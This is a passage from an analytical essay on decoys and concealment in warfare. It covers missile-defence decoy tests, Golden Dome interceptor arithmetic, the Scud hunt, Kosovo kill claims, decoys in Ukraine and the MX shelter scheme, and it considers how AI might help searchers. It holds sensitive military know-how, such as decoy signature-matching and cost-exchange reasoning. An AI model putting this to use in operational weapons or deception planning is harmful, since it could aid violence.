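| March and October 2002 | One large balloon and two small ones | Large about 3 times, small a third to a half | Two hits |
| December 2002 to 2005 | Not tested, as the interceptors failed early | – | Three misses |
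| 2006 and 2007 | None | – | One glancing blow, one hit |
| 2008 | Balloons failed to deploy | – | Hit |
| 2010 to 2013 | Planned, but the interceptors failed | – | Three misses |
| 2014 | Apparently two | Unknown; officials rated the task near the minimum difficulty | Hit |
| 2017 | One | Much dimmer | Hit |

Brightness matters because the kill vehicle's sensor can measure little else until a second or two before impact. Until then, every object is a point of light with no visible shape, and the sensor measures only its brightness in several infrared bands and how it fluctuates. By the time shapes are visible, a wrong choice is almost impossible to correct. Wright calculates that even an advanced kill vehicle could move only about 20 metres sideways in its last second, while the objects may be hundreds of metres apart.

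In the 1999 test, the kill vehicle detected the balloon first. The balloon was so much brighter than the expected warhead that the vehicle's computer could reject it without comparing it with any other object. In a July 2000 test, a balloon failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, the general in charge, said on camera that "the decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected" and called this a problem for the system. A different fault ended the test before anyone could see how serious the problem was.

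Wright also reports that the 1997 test and a second fly-by in 1998 included objects that the kill vehicle could not distinguish from the warhead. The intercept tests left those objects out. The testers also made the kill vehicle's task easier by spinning the mock warhead to keep it steady, although a real one might tumble and flicker. In at least one test, they also seem to have released the objects almost in line with the approaching kill vehicle, which kept them all in its narrow field of view.

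Starting with easy decoys was defensible, because the tests were mainly meant to show that one object could hit another at more than 7 kilometres a second, and choosing the wrong target would have made the results harder to interpret. But the programme has not advanced very far since. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 warheads destroyed in 20 tests since 1999. Only two of those tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and the sun brightly lit the warhead in every successful test. In 2020 a Navy ship destroyed an intercontinental-range target with a smaller interceptor, but again under very favourable conditions.

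Each test of the ground-based system costs $200 million to $300 million, and the Pentagon wants successes that will impress adversaries, so it has little reason to fly a decoy that might fool the system. The test record shows that the system can recognise familiar objects, but it is very little evidence of how well the system would recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Four reviews and one disagreement

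Outside experts have repeatedly identified discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys and rocket parts, as the system's central weakness. JASON found in 2010 that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, had a good record of hitting warheads, but "under conditions that often do not challenge the discrimination capabilities" of the system, according to a summary released in 2016 and quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the system depended on discrimination and that the importance of doing it reliably "cannot be overemphasized". A committee of the National Academies concluded in 2012 that no practical system could avoid the problem. In 2025 the American Physical Society still considered it unsolved, and did not expect the existing system to protect reliably within 15 years against anything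 beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

The critics are connected to one another. Postol, Wright and Steve Fetter all worked on the 2000 study of balloon decoys, and Fetter also worked on the American Physical Society's study. Laura Grego, who co-chaired the Society's study, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which published the 2000 study. But their account of the tests doesn't depend on their opinion of missile defence. A Pentagon report also found that no test from 2010 to 2014 included complex countermeasures, and David Montague, one of the leaders of the Academies' committee, had been president of a missile division at Lockheed Martin.

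The reviews differ on whether a better searcher could solve the problem of telling warheads from decoys. JASON doubted that a defence could do so at a reasonable cost, though it said much remained to be learned about how well countermeasures would work in practice. Montague was more hopeful. He told reporters that all the components needed for discrimination already existed but the Pentagon had not used them properly, according to Physics Today's *Experts say improvements are needed in US missile defense system* (2012).

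Some of the poor record comes from rushed development rather than physics. According to the American Physical Society, President George W. Bush set a 2004 deadline for the first deployment, and the Missile Defense Agency used prototype designs and cut short its engineering to meet it. Most of the interceptors went into their silos before their design had passed a single intercept test. Over the next 15 years, the agency made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle. A far more intelligent searcher would presumably avoid many of these mistakes, so it would start out better than the American record suggests.

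### Watching longer with two kinds of sensor

The Academies' committee proposed redesigning the system around long observation. X-band radars, which use wavelengths of about three centimetres, would follow the cloud of objects for much of its flight, while infrared and visible-light sensors on the approaching interceptors watched the same objects. The radars and interceptors would keep exchanging data, and the defence would shoot, look at the result and shoot again if necessary.

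Combining radar and infrared sensors could help because they measure different things. A radar echo depends on an object's shape, material and movement, while its infrared brightness depends on its size, temperature and surface finish. A decoy that matches the warhead on one sensor may not match it on the other. The two sensors' errors are also more likely to be independent than the errors from two looks by the same sensor. Long observation also records how each object turns, so a decoy has to wobble convincingly and show the same wobble to both sensors at the same moments.

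Shooting in sequence lets the defence use each shot as a probe. A kill vehicle that hits an empty balloon should produce a different flash from one that hits a heavy warhead. With 20 perfectly matched objects, a defence that never missed and could always tell what it had destroyed would need 10.5 shots on average to hit the warhead, compared with 20 if it had to fire at every object at once. The first kill vehicle can also send back close-range sensor data to help guide the next one.

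These gains depend on the enemy making a mistake that at least one sensor can detect. If the balloons are well matched, watching for longer may expose a strange wobble, but it won't help if there is no difference to detect. Montague said that the physics was well understood "by the people who need to know". He may have been right, but outsiders can't check his claim because it rests on secret measurements.

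The Pentagon never built the system, so the test record neither supports nor refutes the proposal. Instead, it built a large radar in Alaska, which can follow several missiles at once but uses a longer wavelength and picks up less detail. It also put simple sensors on commercial satellites to detect the flash of an impact. The American Physical Society thinks these sensors might tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, but is less sure they could tell a warhead from part of a rocket.

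Long observation also gives the attacker more time to interfere. A one-megaton nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the system's main tracking radars could not follow objects behind it. The attacker could hide the warhead this way without making convincing decoys.

### More shots

A defence that can't identify the warhead can try to hit every object that might be it. The present system has too few interceptors to do this. To allow for misses, it would fire four or five at each object. If each shot had the 55% success rate seen in tests, and failures were independent, four shots would give a 96% chance of a hit. But 44 interceptors fired in fours can engage only 11 objects, so one warhead and ten convincing balloon decoys would use them all. Each interceptor costs about $70 million, so the defence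 would spend about $280 million on every balloon.

Even the 96% is optimistic, because all four kill vehicles may have the same design flaw or accept the same balloon as the warhead.

The next interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which reduces the need to tell warheads from decoys. The Pentagon plans to deploy 21 of these interceptors, with the first due in 2028, and expects the programme to cost $18 billion over its lifetime. If each carried five kill vehicles, an illustrative number, they could attack 105 objects with one shot apiece. That would be a real improvement against a country with a few missiles and a few decoys, but 105 is far fewer than the 502 objects in the attack that Sessler and colleagues imagined.

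### Waiting for the air to remove the decoys

The defence can also wait for the atmosphere to slow the balloons, so it doesn't need a sophisticated way to tell them from warheads. The best combat evidence for missile defence comes partly from systems that intercept inside the atmosphere. In April 2024, about 60 Iranian ballistic missiles fired at Israel survived launch and early flight. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60% to 80% of them. Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* cautions that Iranian missiles in a later exchange used few or no decoys or other countermeasures, and that Israel is about the size of New Jersey.

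A long-range warhead falls much faster than a shorter-range one. The air strips away its light decoys only in the last minute of flight, and perhaps not fully until the last ten seconds. An interceptor that waits for this must therefore start close to the target. The US Army's THAAD system, designed to protect areas the size of a military base from shorter-range missiles, would need a much faster interceptor to stop long-range warheads this way. General Michael Guetlein, asked how many American cities THAAD or Patriot batteries currently protect, answered "Today, none", according to The Cipher Brief.

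Very cheap interceptors could change these sums. If sensors in space could predict a warhead's path accurately enough, a small drone could wait in front of it. The drone would not need to be fast, because the warhead's own speed would supply the energy to destroy it. If a drone cost $30,000 and the defence used five for each of ten warheads, stopping all the warheads from one missile would cost $1.5 million, while the missile might cost $30 million. Balloon decoys would add little to the defence's costs, because it would send the drones only after air drag had revealed which objects were balloons.

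This ratio favours the defence by 20 to 1, but only at the place where the missile arrives, and the attacker chooses that place after the drones are in position. To match each additional missile, the defence must add $1.5 million of drones at every place it wants to protect equally, so it loses its advantage once there are more than 20 such places. A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in two minutes, 5 in one minute and less than 1 in ten seconds. A large city would therefore need several groups of drones, and the number depends heavily on how early the sensors can recognise the warhead.

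The attacker could respond by adding small fins that make the warhead swerve, or by setting it to explode above the drones' reach. Even without these countermeasures, a defence with a 97% chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 74% chance of stopping all ten. The case for cheap interceptors is stronger for missile silos, where a country can accept some losses, than for cities. Panda (2026), in *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, similarly argues for defending selected areas instead of the entire country.

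### Golden Dome and striking before the decoys are out

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the whole United States. The order calls for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, while the decoys are still aboard, so the searcher doesn't need to tell them from the warhead. Obering, a former director of the Missile Defense Agency, argues in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026) that technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s.

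An interceptor in orbit must be close enough to reach a missile while its engine is still burning, but satellites move constantly, so most are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile is launched. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calculates how many interceptors the United States would need. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the burn time left after the defence has detected the launch and decided to fire. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the defence takes 30 seconds to respond and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second, the reach is 280 kilometres. Defending against four such missiles from one North Korean base would take more than 5,000 interceptors in orbit.

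The number needed is proportional to one over the square of the reach, so halving the reach quadruples the number. The table applies this rule to missiles from a small launch area. It sets the number at 1 for a defence that responds in 30 seconds and a missile that burns for 190 seconds, which is about the burn time Stein and colleagues assume for China's newer silo-based missiles.

| Response time | 190-second burn | 100-second burn | 60-second burn |
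|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 1.2 | 8.5 | 114 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 5.2 | 28 |
| 15 seconds | 0.8 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Instant | 0.7 | 2.6 | 7 |

Faster decisions help the defence, especially against fast-burning missiles, but the attacker can gain more by shortening the burn. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 estimate that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5% heavier than a slower-burning one. An earlier estimate found that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than a fifth. Even a defence that responded instantly to a 60-second missile would need more satellites than one that took 30 seconds to respond to a 100-second missile.

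American officials expect AI to help mainly with speed. Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, calls its command-and-control system the programme's "secret sauce", and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in that system. But software can shorten only part of the response. A 2003 study assumed that clouds might hide a solid-fuelled missile for its first 30 seconds, and that the defence would then need another 15 seconds to work out where it was going. Perfect software could remove most of those 15 seconds, which would reduce the number of satellites needed against a missile that burns for 100 seconds by nearly 40%. To reduce the number further, the defence would need sensors that detect the launch earlier.

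A defence that fires within seconds is also easier to trick. An attacker could launch cheap, unarmed rockets whose exhaust looks like that of a real missile. Such a decoy costs far more than a balloon, but countering it can still cost the defence far more than it costs the attacker. If the defence can't tell the decoy from a real missile in time, it needs as many interceptors for one as for the other. In the North Korean example, each additional missile in a simultaneous launch requires more than 1,250 extra interceptors in orbit. At $1.3 million each, the lowest price that Stein and colleagues consider, those would cost over $1.6 billion, excluding launch costs, and the defence would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

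Guetlein has said that the United States will not produce these interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Another option is to use them after the missile's engines stop. According to Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), by two MIT physicists, this would give each interceptor perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target instead of less than three. The defence would need fewer interceptors, but the missile would already have released its decoys.

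### What better software could do with the decoys

Better software could extract more information from the defence's measurements of objects already coasting through space. It could combine radar and infrared records, detect small irregularities in an object's motion and update its estimates after every shot. It could also reduce the defence's dependence on knowing the targets beforehand, the weakness exposed in 1997. An AI system could simulate thousands of warheads and decoys that an enemy might build and learn which differences between the two tend to remain across designs, rather than compare its measurements with a short list of known objects.

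In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office reported that the Missile Defense Agency's simulations lagged behind realistic threats, including their countermeasures and debris. Better simulations would help most against attackers whose decoys are good but imperfect, which may be most attackers. They would not help if the warhead and decoys differed only in a property that the sensors don't measure, such as the mass of whatever is inside a metal-coated balloon. Measuring that would require a new kind of instrument. Even after identifying the warhead correctly, the defence would need an interceptor in range to stop it.

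In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect for the foreseeable future of a defence that could stop a major Russian or Chinese attack. Such a defence would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads, accompanied by dozens of decoys and other sophisticated countermeasures. Their conclusion is strongest for attacks of that size, because the number of missiles and warheads alone could exhaust the defence. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) add that Russia could respond by rapidly putting more warheads on its existing missiles. Forecasts for smaller attacks are less certain, because they assume that the Pentagon will keep developing sensors and interceptors at roughly its past pace. AI could shorten the design work considerably, though factories and launches would still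 take time.

Golden Dome's leaders now say they will start with more limited goals, such as stopping an attack by a country like North Korea. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the programme has a projected budget of $180 billion, while independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. Its first large tests in 2026 examined command software and the links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein disclosed few details about the tests and none about decoys.

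## Dummy weapons and mobile launchers in Iraq, Kosovo and Ukraine

Missile defences have faced decoys mainly in tests arranged by their own side, but air forces have often had to find real weapons among fakes in war. After two wars, investigators checked what the bombs had hit, and both times it was far less than the pilots had claimed.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to force it out of Kuwait. Within a day or so, Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel. The missiles were inaccurate and carried small warheads, but the coalition feared that its Arab members would leave if Israel struck back. It therefore had to find the launchers, large trucks that could raise a missile, fire it and drive away. Iraq had about 36 launchers, as well as decoys, some bought from East Germany and others copied locally.

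*Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (Kipphut, 2003) counts 1,460 strikes against Scud-related targets. Half hit fixed launch sites or structures that might hide a launcher, such as highway overpasses, and 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Only 15%, or about 215 strikes, were aimed at launchers in the open. Aircraft flew roughly 1,000 more sorties in search of launchers but bombed other targets instead. These sorties largely explain the higher total of 2,493 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

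Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 mobile launchers. According to the US Department of Defense, most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that resembled Scuds. Kipphut found no technical evidence that the coalition destroyed any. The coalition may still have destroyed a few, since Iraq later declared only 19 launchers to United Nations inspectors. However, some inspectors suspected that Iraq was hiding others.

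Inspectors on the ground couldn't tell the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. But pilots also attacked things Iraq had not built as decoys, including fuel tankers on the road to Jordan and perhaps Bedouin tents, whose long, warm shapes looked like launchers at night. At a press conference on 30 January, American commanders showed a video of what they said were at least three launchers under attack. The vehicles were probably fuel trucks.

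The aircraft's sensors were a large part of the problem, and a far more intelligent analyst would have learned little more from the same infrared images. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2026), by the pseudonymous military writer secretaryrofdefenserock, describes a pre-war test in which American aircraft had less than a 50% chance of finding a launcher even when the crews knew its exact coordinates. During the war, crews saw 42 launches and managed to attack after only eight. The Iraqis fired mostly at night, sent orders by landline or courier instead of radio, and drove off within minutes.

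Better judgement would have helped planners choose targets. In December 1990 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that Iraq had dispersed its mobile launchers and that attacking them would be very difficult. Planners still concentrated on the fixed sites in western Iraq, and Iraq never fired from them. Kipphut thinks the sites may have been a deliberate deception. Whether or not Iraq intended this, the sites drew bombs away from the mobile launchers.

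The kill claims should also have aroused suspicion. No pre-war estimate put the number of Iraqi launchers much above 36, and if Iraq had 36, at least 64 of the 100 reported kills were false. The claims were more believable because Iraq's firing slowed, from 49 missiles in the first ten days to 39 in the rest of the war. The air patrols probably slowed the crews by forcing them to hide and move. But the firing picked up again in the last two weeks, which is hard to explain if the coalition had destroyed most of the launchers.

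### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days while Yugoslav forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. When the bombing stopped, the American defence secretary said NATO had destroyed more than a third of the armoured vehicles in Kosovo and more than half of the artillery. *Disjointed War*, a study by RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the military, compares the first official figures with two later counts. Hansard (2000) also reports the wrecks NATO found on the ground.

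| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Joint Chiefs, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, from a leaked draft, 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrecks confirmed by NATO | 26 | 12 | – |

The 14 and the 26 in the first column are compatible because NATO's 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. The dispute is about the other 67 vehicles in NATO's figure of 93. NATO's reviewers counted a strike as successful if at least two sources supported it, such as a pilot's report and a cockpit video. Such evidence could confirm that a bomb had hit something that looked like a tank, but not that it had destroyed a tank.

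NATO said the wrecks were missing because the Serbs had towed them away. RAND doubts that they moved many. Investigators found no drag marks, and the Serbs had few heavy recovery vehicles and would have had to use them under constant threat from the air. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show its tank stock falling from 1,025 to 1,016 over the year. That drop of nine is suspect, since NATO found 14 wrecked tanks, but a loss of dozens would be hard to reconcile with the declarations.

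A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine alleges that the reviewers could make a case for only 77 kills, and reached 93 by counting 16 multiple hits as separate vehicles. *True Blue*, in the same magazine, defends the review as honest and detailed, and points out that Newsweek's leaked document was a working draft by a team studying the effects of different munitions. This is a fair criticism of the charge that the Air Force suppressed a report, but it doesn't account for the missing tanks.

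Some Serb vehicles did disappear from the battlefield. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes returning to six places he had attacked as an American pilot. At one, witnesses confirmed that he had destroyed a self-propelled gun and said that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had later removed other damaged vehicles. Witnesses generally confirmed his reports when he had seen the target himself, but not in the one case where he had inferred it. In that case, he had attacked a barn because heavy vehicles had left muddy tracks between it and empty earthworks of the kind that sheltered Serb tanks. Inference from indirect clues can evidently mislead a searcher, and a hider can fake such clues. Haun calls his evidence anecdotal, and unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

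Decoys made up a smaller share of NATO's official count than their fame suggests. The Independent reported that, of 181 claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns, NATO accepted 93, classed 19 as duplicates, could not confirm 60 and identified only nine, or 5%, as decoys. The true share may be higher, because a bombed wooden gun leaves little for an investigator to find weeks later. If all 60 unconfirmed targets were decoys, the share would be 38%.

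The Serbs also used decoys to exploit NATO's slowness. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, a Yugoslav official claimed that missile crews fired and then replaced their batteries with mock-ups, so that only the mock-ups were there by the time NATO had studied its photographs and sent a bomber.

The Serbs lost little by hiding their tanks, because NATO had no army on the ground for the tanks to fight. Soldiers could leave them under cover and drive from village to village in civilian cars, which NATO forbade its pilots to attack. Haun therefore considers the number of wrecked tanks a poor measure of success. The air force had made the Serbs hide their armour, but it had not stopped them from expelling people. Even when Albanian guerrillas attacked near Mount Pastrik and drew Yugoslav forces into battle, NATO's bombers may have achieved little. One pilot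 reported "quite a few vehicles" destroyed there, but investigators later found no wrecks or even fragments.

### Wooden launchers and decoy drones in Ukraine

In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers that Ukraine used to destroy ammunition depots far behind the Russian lines. Russia badly wanted to destroy the launchers, so Ukraine set out wooden copies. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks.

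The figure comes from an anonymous Ukrainian official, who had reason to exaggerate, but Russia's announcements are consistent with it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) quotes an American diplomat as saying, "They've claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent." The coalition's claims of Scud kills in Iraq were inflated in the same way.

Ukraine's General Staff won't discuss its decoys, and reliable prices are scarce, but a decoy can be worth building even if it rarely draws a missile. If a wooden launcher cost $10,000 and a cruise missile $1 million, for example, the decoy would pay for itself with just a 1% chance of drawing a missile. According to DW, firing at a decoy also reveals where the attacker's own weapons are.

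Russia uses the same methods. In late 2026 it was setting out inexpensive inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026).

Russia also mixes cheap decoy drones into its attacks on Ukrainian cities. These carry little or no explosive, and some have a reflector that makes them look bigger on radar. They are a good investment if Ukraine fires an expensive missile at each one, but a much poorer one if it uses its cheap interceptor drones. A decoy that has to fly hundreds of kilometres probably costs more than an interceptor, so Ukraine can afford to shoot down every drone without first working out which ones are armed.

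Decoy drones can still help by keeping defenders busy. A crew chasing an empty drone can't chase an armed one, and a large attack may contain more drones than there are crews. But the reflector changes only the radar echo. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a defence that combines ground and airborne radars with other sensors and software, which gives it more chances to notice a mismatch. Russia has also changed its armed drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia stepped up its attacks with jet-powered models while Ukraine developed its interceptors. A faster drone gives defenders less time to identify it, but a slow decoy flying beside it is easy to recognise.

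### Drones that keep watching

The Serb trick with the mock-up batteries depended on gaps in NATO's surveillance. In 1999 NATO had the Predator, a drone that could circle over a target and film it, but Haun recalls that it was rarely available. By 2026 both armies in Ukraine had cheap drones over much of the front. A drone that is still overhead after a launcher fires can film the crew driving away and the mock-up arriving.

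When the searcher watches continuously, a decoy needs a believable history as well as a believable appearance. A real launcher leaves tracks when it arrives, its engine warms up and cools down, and people bring it fuel and ammunition. If an inflatable copy stands in a field for three days without any of this, a patient observer will become suspicious even if every photograph is convincing.

Decoy makers can supply some of the missing signs. A heater in place of the engine shows up on a thermal camera, and a small transmitter can imitate a unit's radio traffic. Activity is harder to fake. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that Russian forces have placed dummy air-defence crews along roads in occupied territory. Mannequins may fool a drone passing overhead, but they don't move around or run for cover when it comes closer.

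It may be cheaper to make the real weapon show fewer signs of activity. A launcher that sits cold and silent under a net gives a watcher very little to distinguish it from a decoy. Iraqi troops in 1991 went further and put wreckage beside working vehicles so that pilots would think they had already destroyed them. This is a form of anti-simulation in which the real weapon is made to look like a wreck instead of a decoy. However, a weapon can't stay cold and silent while it fights.

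AI target recognition lets an army examine far more video than people could watch. A program trained on labelled pictures of tanks, launchers and dummies learns which features separate them. It can then pick out suspicious objects for a human or guide a drone during its final approach. A Ukrainian company's AI targeting module came third among more than 60 entries in a NATO contest on attacking airfields (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian AI targeting module placed third among 60-plus entries in NATO contest*). Russia's inflatable aircraft would be a good test of such a module. There is little public evidence on how often recognition software mistakes decoys for real targets, so a high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a program can tell them apart.

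An AI program on board a drone sees the target for a few seconds through one camera, so a good inflatable decoy may deceive it. But a program at headquarters can compare weeks of video, heat readings and radio intercepts, and a decoy has to resemble a real weapon in all of them.

All this depends on keeping enough drones in the air, which is difficult over a large country that can shoot them down. In 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran for weeks with much better sensors than the coalition had in 1991. According to secretaryrofdefenserock, citing the Washington Post, the CIA concluded that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers. The public doesn't know how much of the bombing was aimed at the launchers. Iran also relied heavily on underground storage, so the case is better evidence for concealment and mobility than for decoys.

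### How a decoy ages

A missile defence may face a particular decoy only once, but in a long war the searcher sees the same design repeatedly and can check each time whether it was right. A real launcher usually burns when hit, and its ammunition may explode, while a wooden one leaves splinters. Analysts or their software can learn from each confirmed case.

This learning has become much faster. American analysts did not learn the full extent of Iraq's Scud decoys until months after the war, and NATO could inspect its targets in Kosovo only once the bombing had stopped. In Ukraine, a second drone can film the result of a strike within minutes. Haun found that, even without AI, the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days in Kosovo.

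A decoy can be worth building even if it soon stops fooling the enemy. If the $10,000 launcher's chance of drawing a $1 million missile starts at 100% and halves with each copy the enemy sees, it falls below the break-even point of 1% at the eighth copy. The first seven copies would have cost $70,000 and drawn about two missiles, together worth $2 million.

Decoys are harder to justify when the searcher's weapons are cheap. If the searcher attacks with $1,000 drones instead of missiles, even a convincing $10,000 decoy must draw ten of them to repay its cost in wasted weapons alone. But a decoy can also repay its cost by wasting the searcher's time. In general, a decoy that costs d is worth its price if c + pm is greater than d, where c is what the searcher spends on checking it, p is the chance that it draws a weapon and m is the weapon's price. Even if it never draws a weapon, it is worth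 building if checking it costs more than building it. For example, if an inflatable costs $5,000 and the hider moves it every night, the searcher has to check it again every day. If each check costs $200 in lost drones and operators' time, the searcher will have spent the price of the decoy in 25 days.

Better AI lowers both terms of this sum. It reduces p by recognising more decoys, and it reduces c because software can examine another hour of video for almost nothing. The hider then has to rely more on delay. If a launcher needs five minutes to fire and leave, a decoy that occupies the searcher for ten minutes gives it enough time, even if the decoy fools nobody after that. A searcher with enough drones to check every object at once would remove this advantage too.

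A decoy can also help the enemy find real equipment. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described Russian troops placing an obvious dummy launcher near real equipment hidden much better. The dummy may hold a drone operator's attention the first few times, but once the Ukrainians know the habit, a dummy gives them a reason to search the surrounding woods. To prevent this, the Russians would have to put most of their dummies where no real equipment is nearby, which takes many more dummies.

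The hider also learns from the searcher's attacks. If a decoy goes untouched for a week while real launchers nearby are attacked, the hider can guess that the searcher has recognised it. The searcher might therefore occasionally attack a known decoy with a cheap drone, so that the hider keeps building the same model. As in missile defence, the searcher can also update its software faster than the hider can replace its decoys. Because the searcher can't learn from a design it has never seen, a hider with an unusually good decoy may do best to keep it in storage until it needs to protect something important.

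## Hidden nuclear forces against a rival with much better AI

A nuclear power hides its missiles mainly to deter an attack, whereas Iraqi crews hid their Scud launchers so that they could keep firing them. An enemy has a strong reason not to attack if it believes that some of the missiles would survive a surprise attack and destroy its cities in return. Strategists call weapons meant to survive and retaliate a second-strike force. Many nuclear missiles sit in fixed underground silos whose locations rivals know. Concealment works only for weapons that move, or that could be in any of many places.

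### A shell game with 200 missiles

In the late 1970s, American officials expected that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy more than 90% of the roughly 1,050 US missiles in silos. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter decided to hide the next American missile, the MX. Medalia (1981) described the plan for Congress in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*. Each of 200 missiles would have its own cluster of 23 shelters in Nevada and Utah, making 4,600 shelters in all. The Soviets would know where every shelter was, but not which ones held missiles.

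Each of the other shelters would hold a dummy, a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete built to match the mass of a missile and its launcher. About twice a year, a giant transporter would move the missile within its cluster. It would stop at all 23 shelters and make an exchange at each, sometimes swapping one dummy for another, so its route would not reveal where it had left the missile. Its weight would not reveal this either, because it would always carry either the missile or a dummy.

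Weight was comparatively easy to match, but a missile in a shelter also gives off heat, noise, radio signals, radiation and traces of rocket fuel, and it has a magnetic signature. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979) listed the countermeasures for an earlier version of the plan. The dummies would include heaters, noise generators and chemicals to imitate the fuel. Transporters would carry nuclear material so that radiation didn't show which one carried a warhead. Shelters with dummies would draw as much electricity as the others and send fault signals at random times. Repair crews would also visit them and behave exactly as they did at a real missile. These countermeasures made up a little over $900 million of a $35 billion programme, not counting the yearly cost of the pretend repairs.

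Arms control made the missiles harder to hide. The United States had to let the Soviets verify by satellite that it had not slipped extra missiles into the shelters. The designers added ports that crews could open for inspection from space, and blocked the entrance to each cluster with a mound of earth that would take at least a day to move. The Soviets would know that each cluster held only one missile, so if they found it, they would also know the other 22 shelters were empty.

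### What a leak would have cost

Suppose the Soviets fired 1,000 warheads, each certain to destroy one shelter. If they chose shelters at random, they would destroy about 43 missiles, because each shelter had a 1-in-23 chance of holding one. If the missiles' locations leaked, they could destroy all 200 missiles with 200 warheads. A partial leak would also help them, as the table shows.

| Shelters per cluster that might hold the missile | Missiles destroyed by 1,000 warheads | Warheads needed to destroy all 200 |
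|---|---|---|
| 23 | 43 | 4,600 |
| 12 | 83 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |

American planners more realistically assumed that the Soviets would have 2,700 accurate warheads for the task, each with an 85% chance of destroying its target. If the Soviets fired each warhead at a different shelter, they would destroy about 100 of the 200 missiles. If they knew which shelters held the missiles, they could fire two warheads at each one, using only 400 warheads and leaving four or five missiles.

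According to Medalia, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, described keeping the missiles' locations secret as "the equivalent of a new technology". A single signature that the dummies failed to match could give away every missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* reported that the office still counted the shelters among five feasible ways to protect the MX. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* listed hiding the missiles among the programme's uncertainties, because there were many signatures to mask and nobody knew what sensors the Soviets might develop. Guy Barasch of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought the secret would hold through the 1980s but worried about "20 or 25 years from now".

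The United States might never have learned that the secret was out. Supporters of the plan replied that the Soviets couldn't be sure either, and would be staking their country's survival on being right. This is a good argument against a searcher with one doubtful clue, but a better searcher could check its clues against each other. Suppose it had one sensor for heat and another for radio signals, and each picked out one shelter per cluster. If both picks were random, they would agree in about one cluster out of 23, and in ten clusters in a row only about once in 40 trillion tries. The searcher could therefore become confident without firing a shot, unless the Americans had faked both signals.

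Even with perfect secrecy, the shelters had to outnumber the warheads. The Reagan administration considered a smaller version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. The Soviets had enough warheads to fire two at every shelter, which would have left about two missiles. The 900 empty shelters would not have saved any, because the Soviets could attack every shelter without knowing which ones were occupied.

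The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the Soviets could have 12,000 warheads for this purpose by 1995. For 100 missiles to survive, the United States would then need 550 missiles and 12,500 shelters. The Soviets could count the shelters, but the Americans could only estimate the number of Soviet warheads. The United States built neither version.

### Looking for submarines

Missile submarines have far more places to hide than the MX would have had. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so a single survivor could do terrible damage. Yet concealment at sea has failed before. During the Cold War, the US Navy placed underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass. Deep water carries sound so well that the microphones could pick up a submarine hundreds of miles away. American ships and aircraft then narrowed its position.

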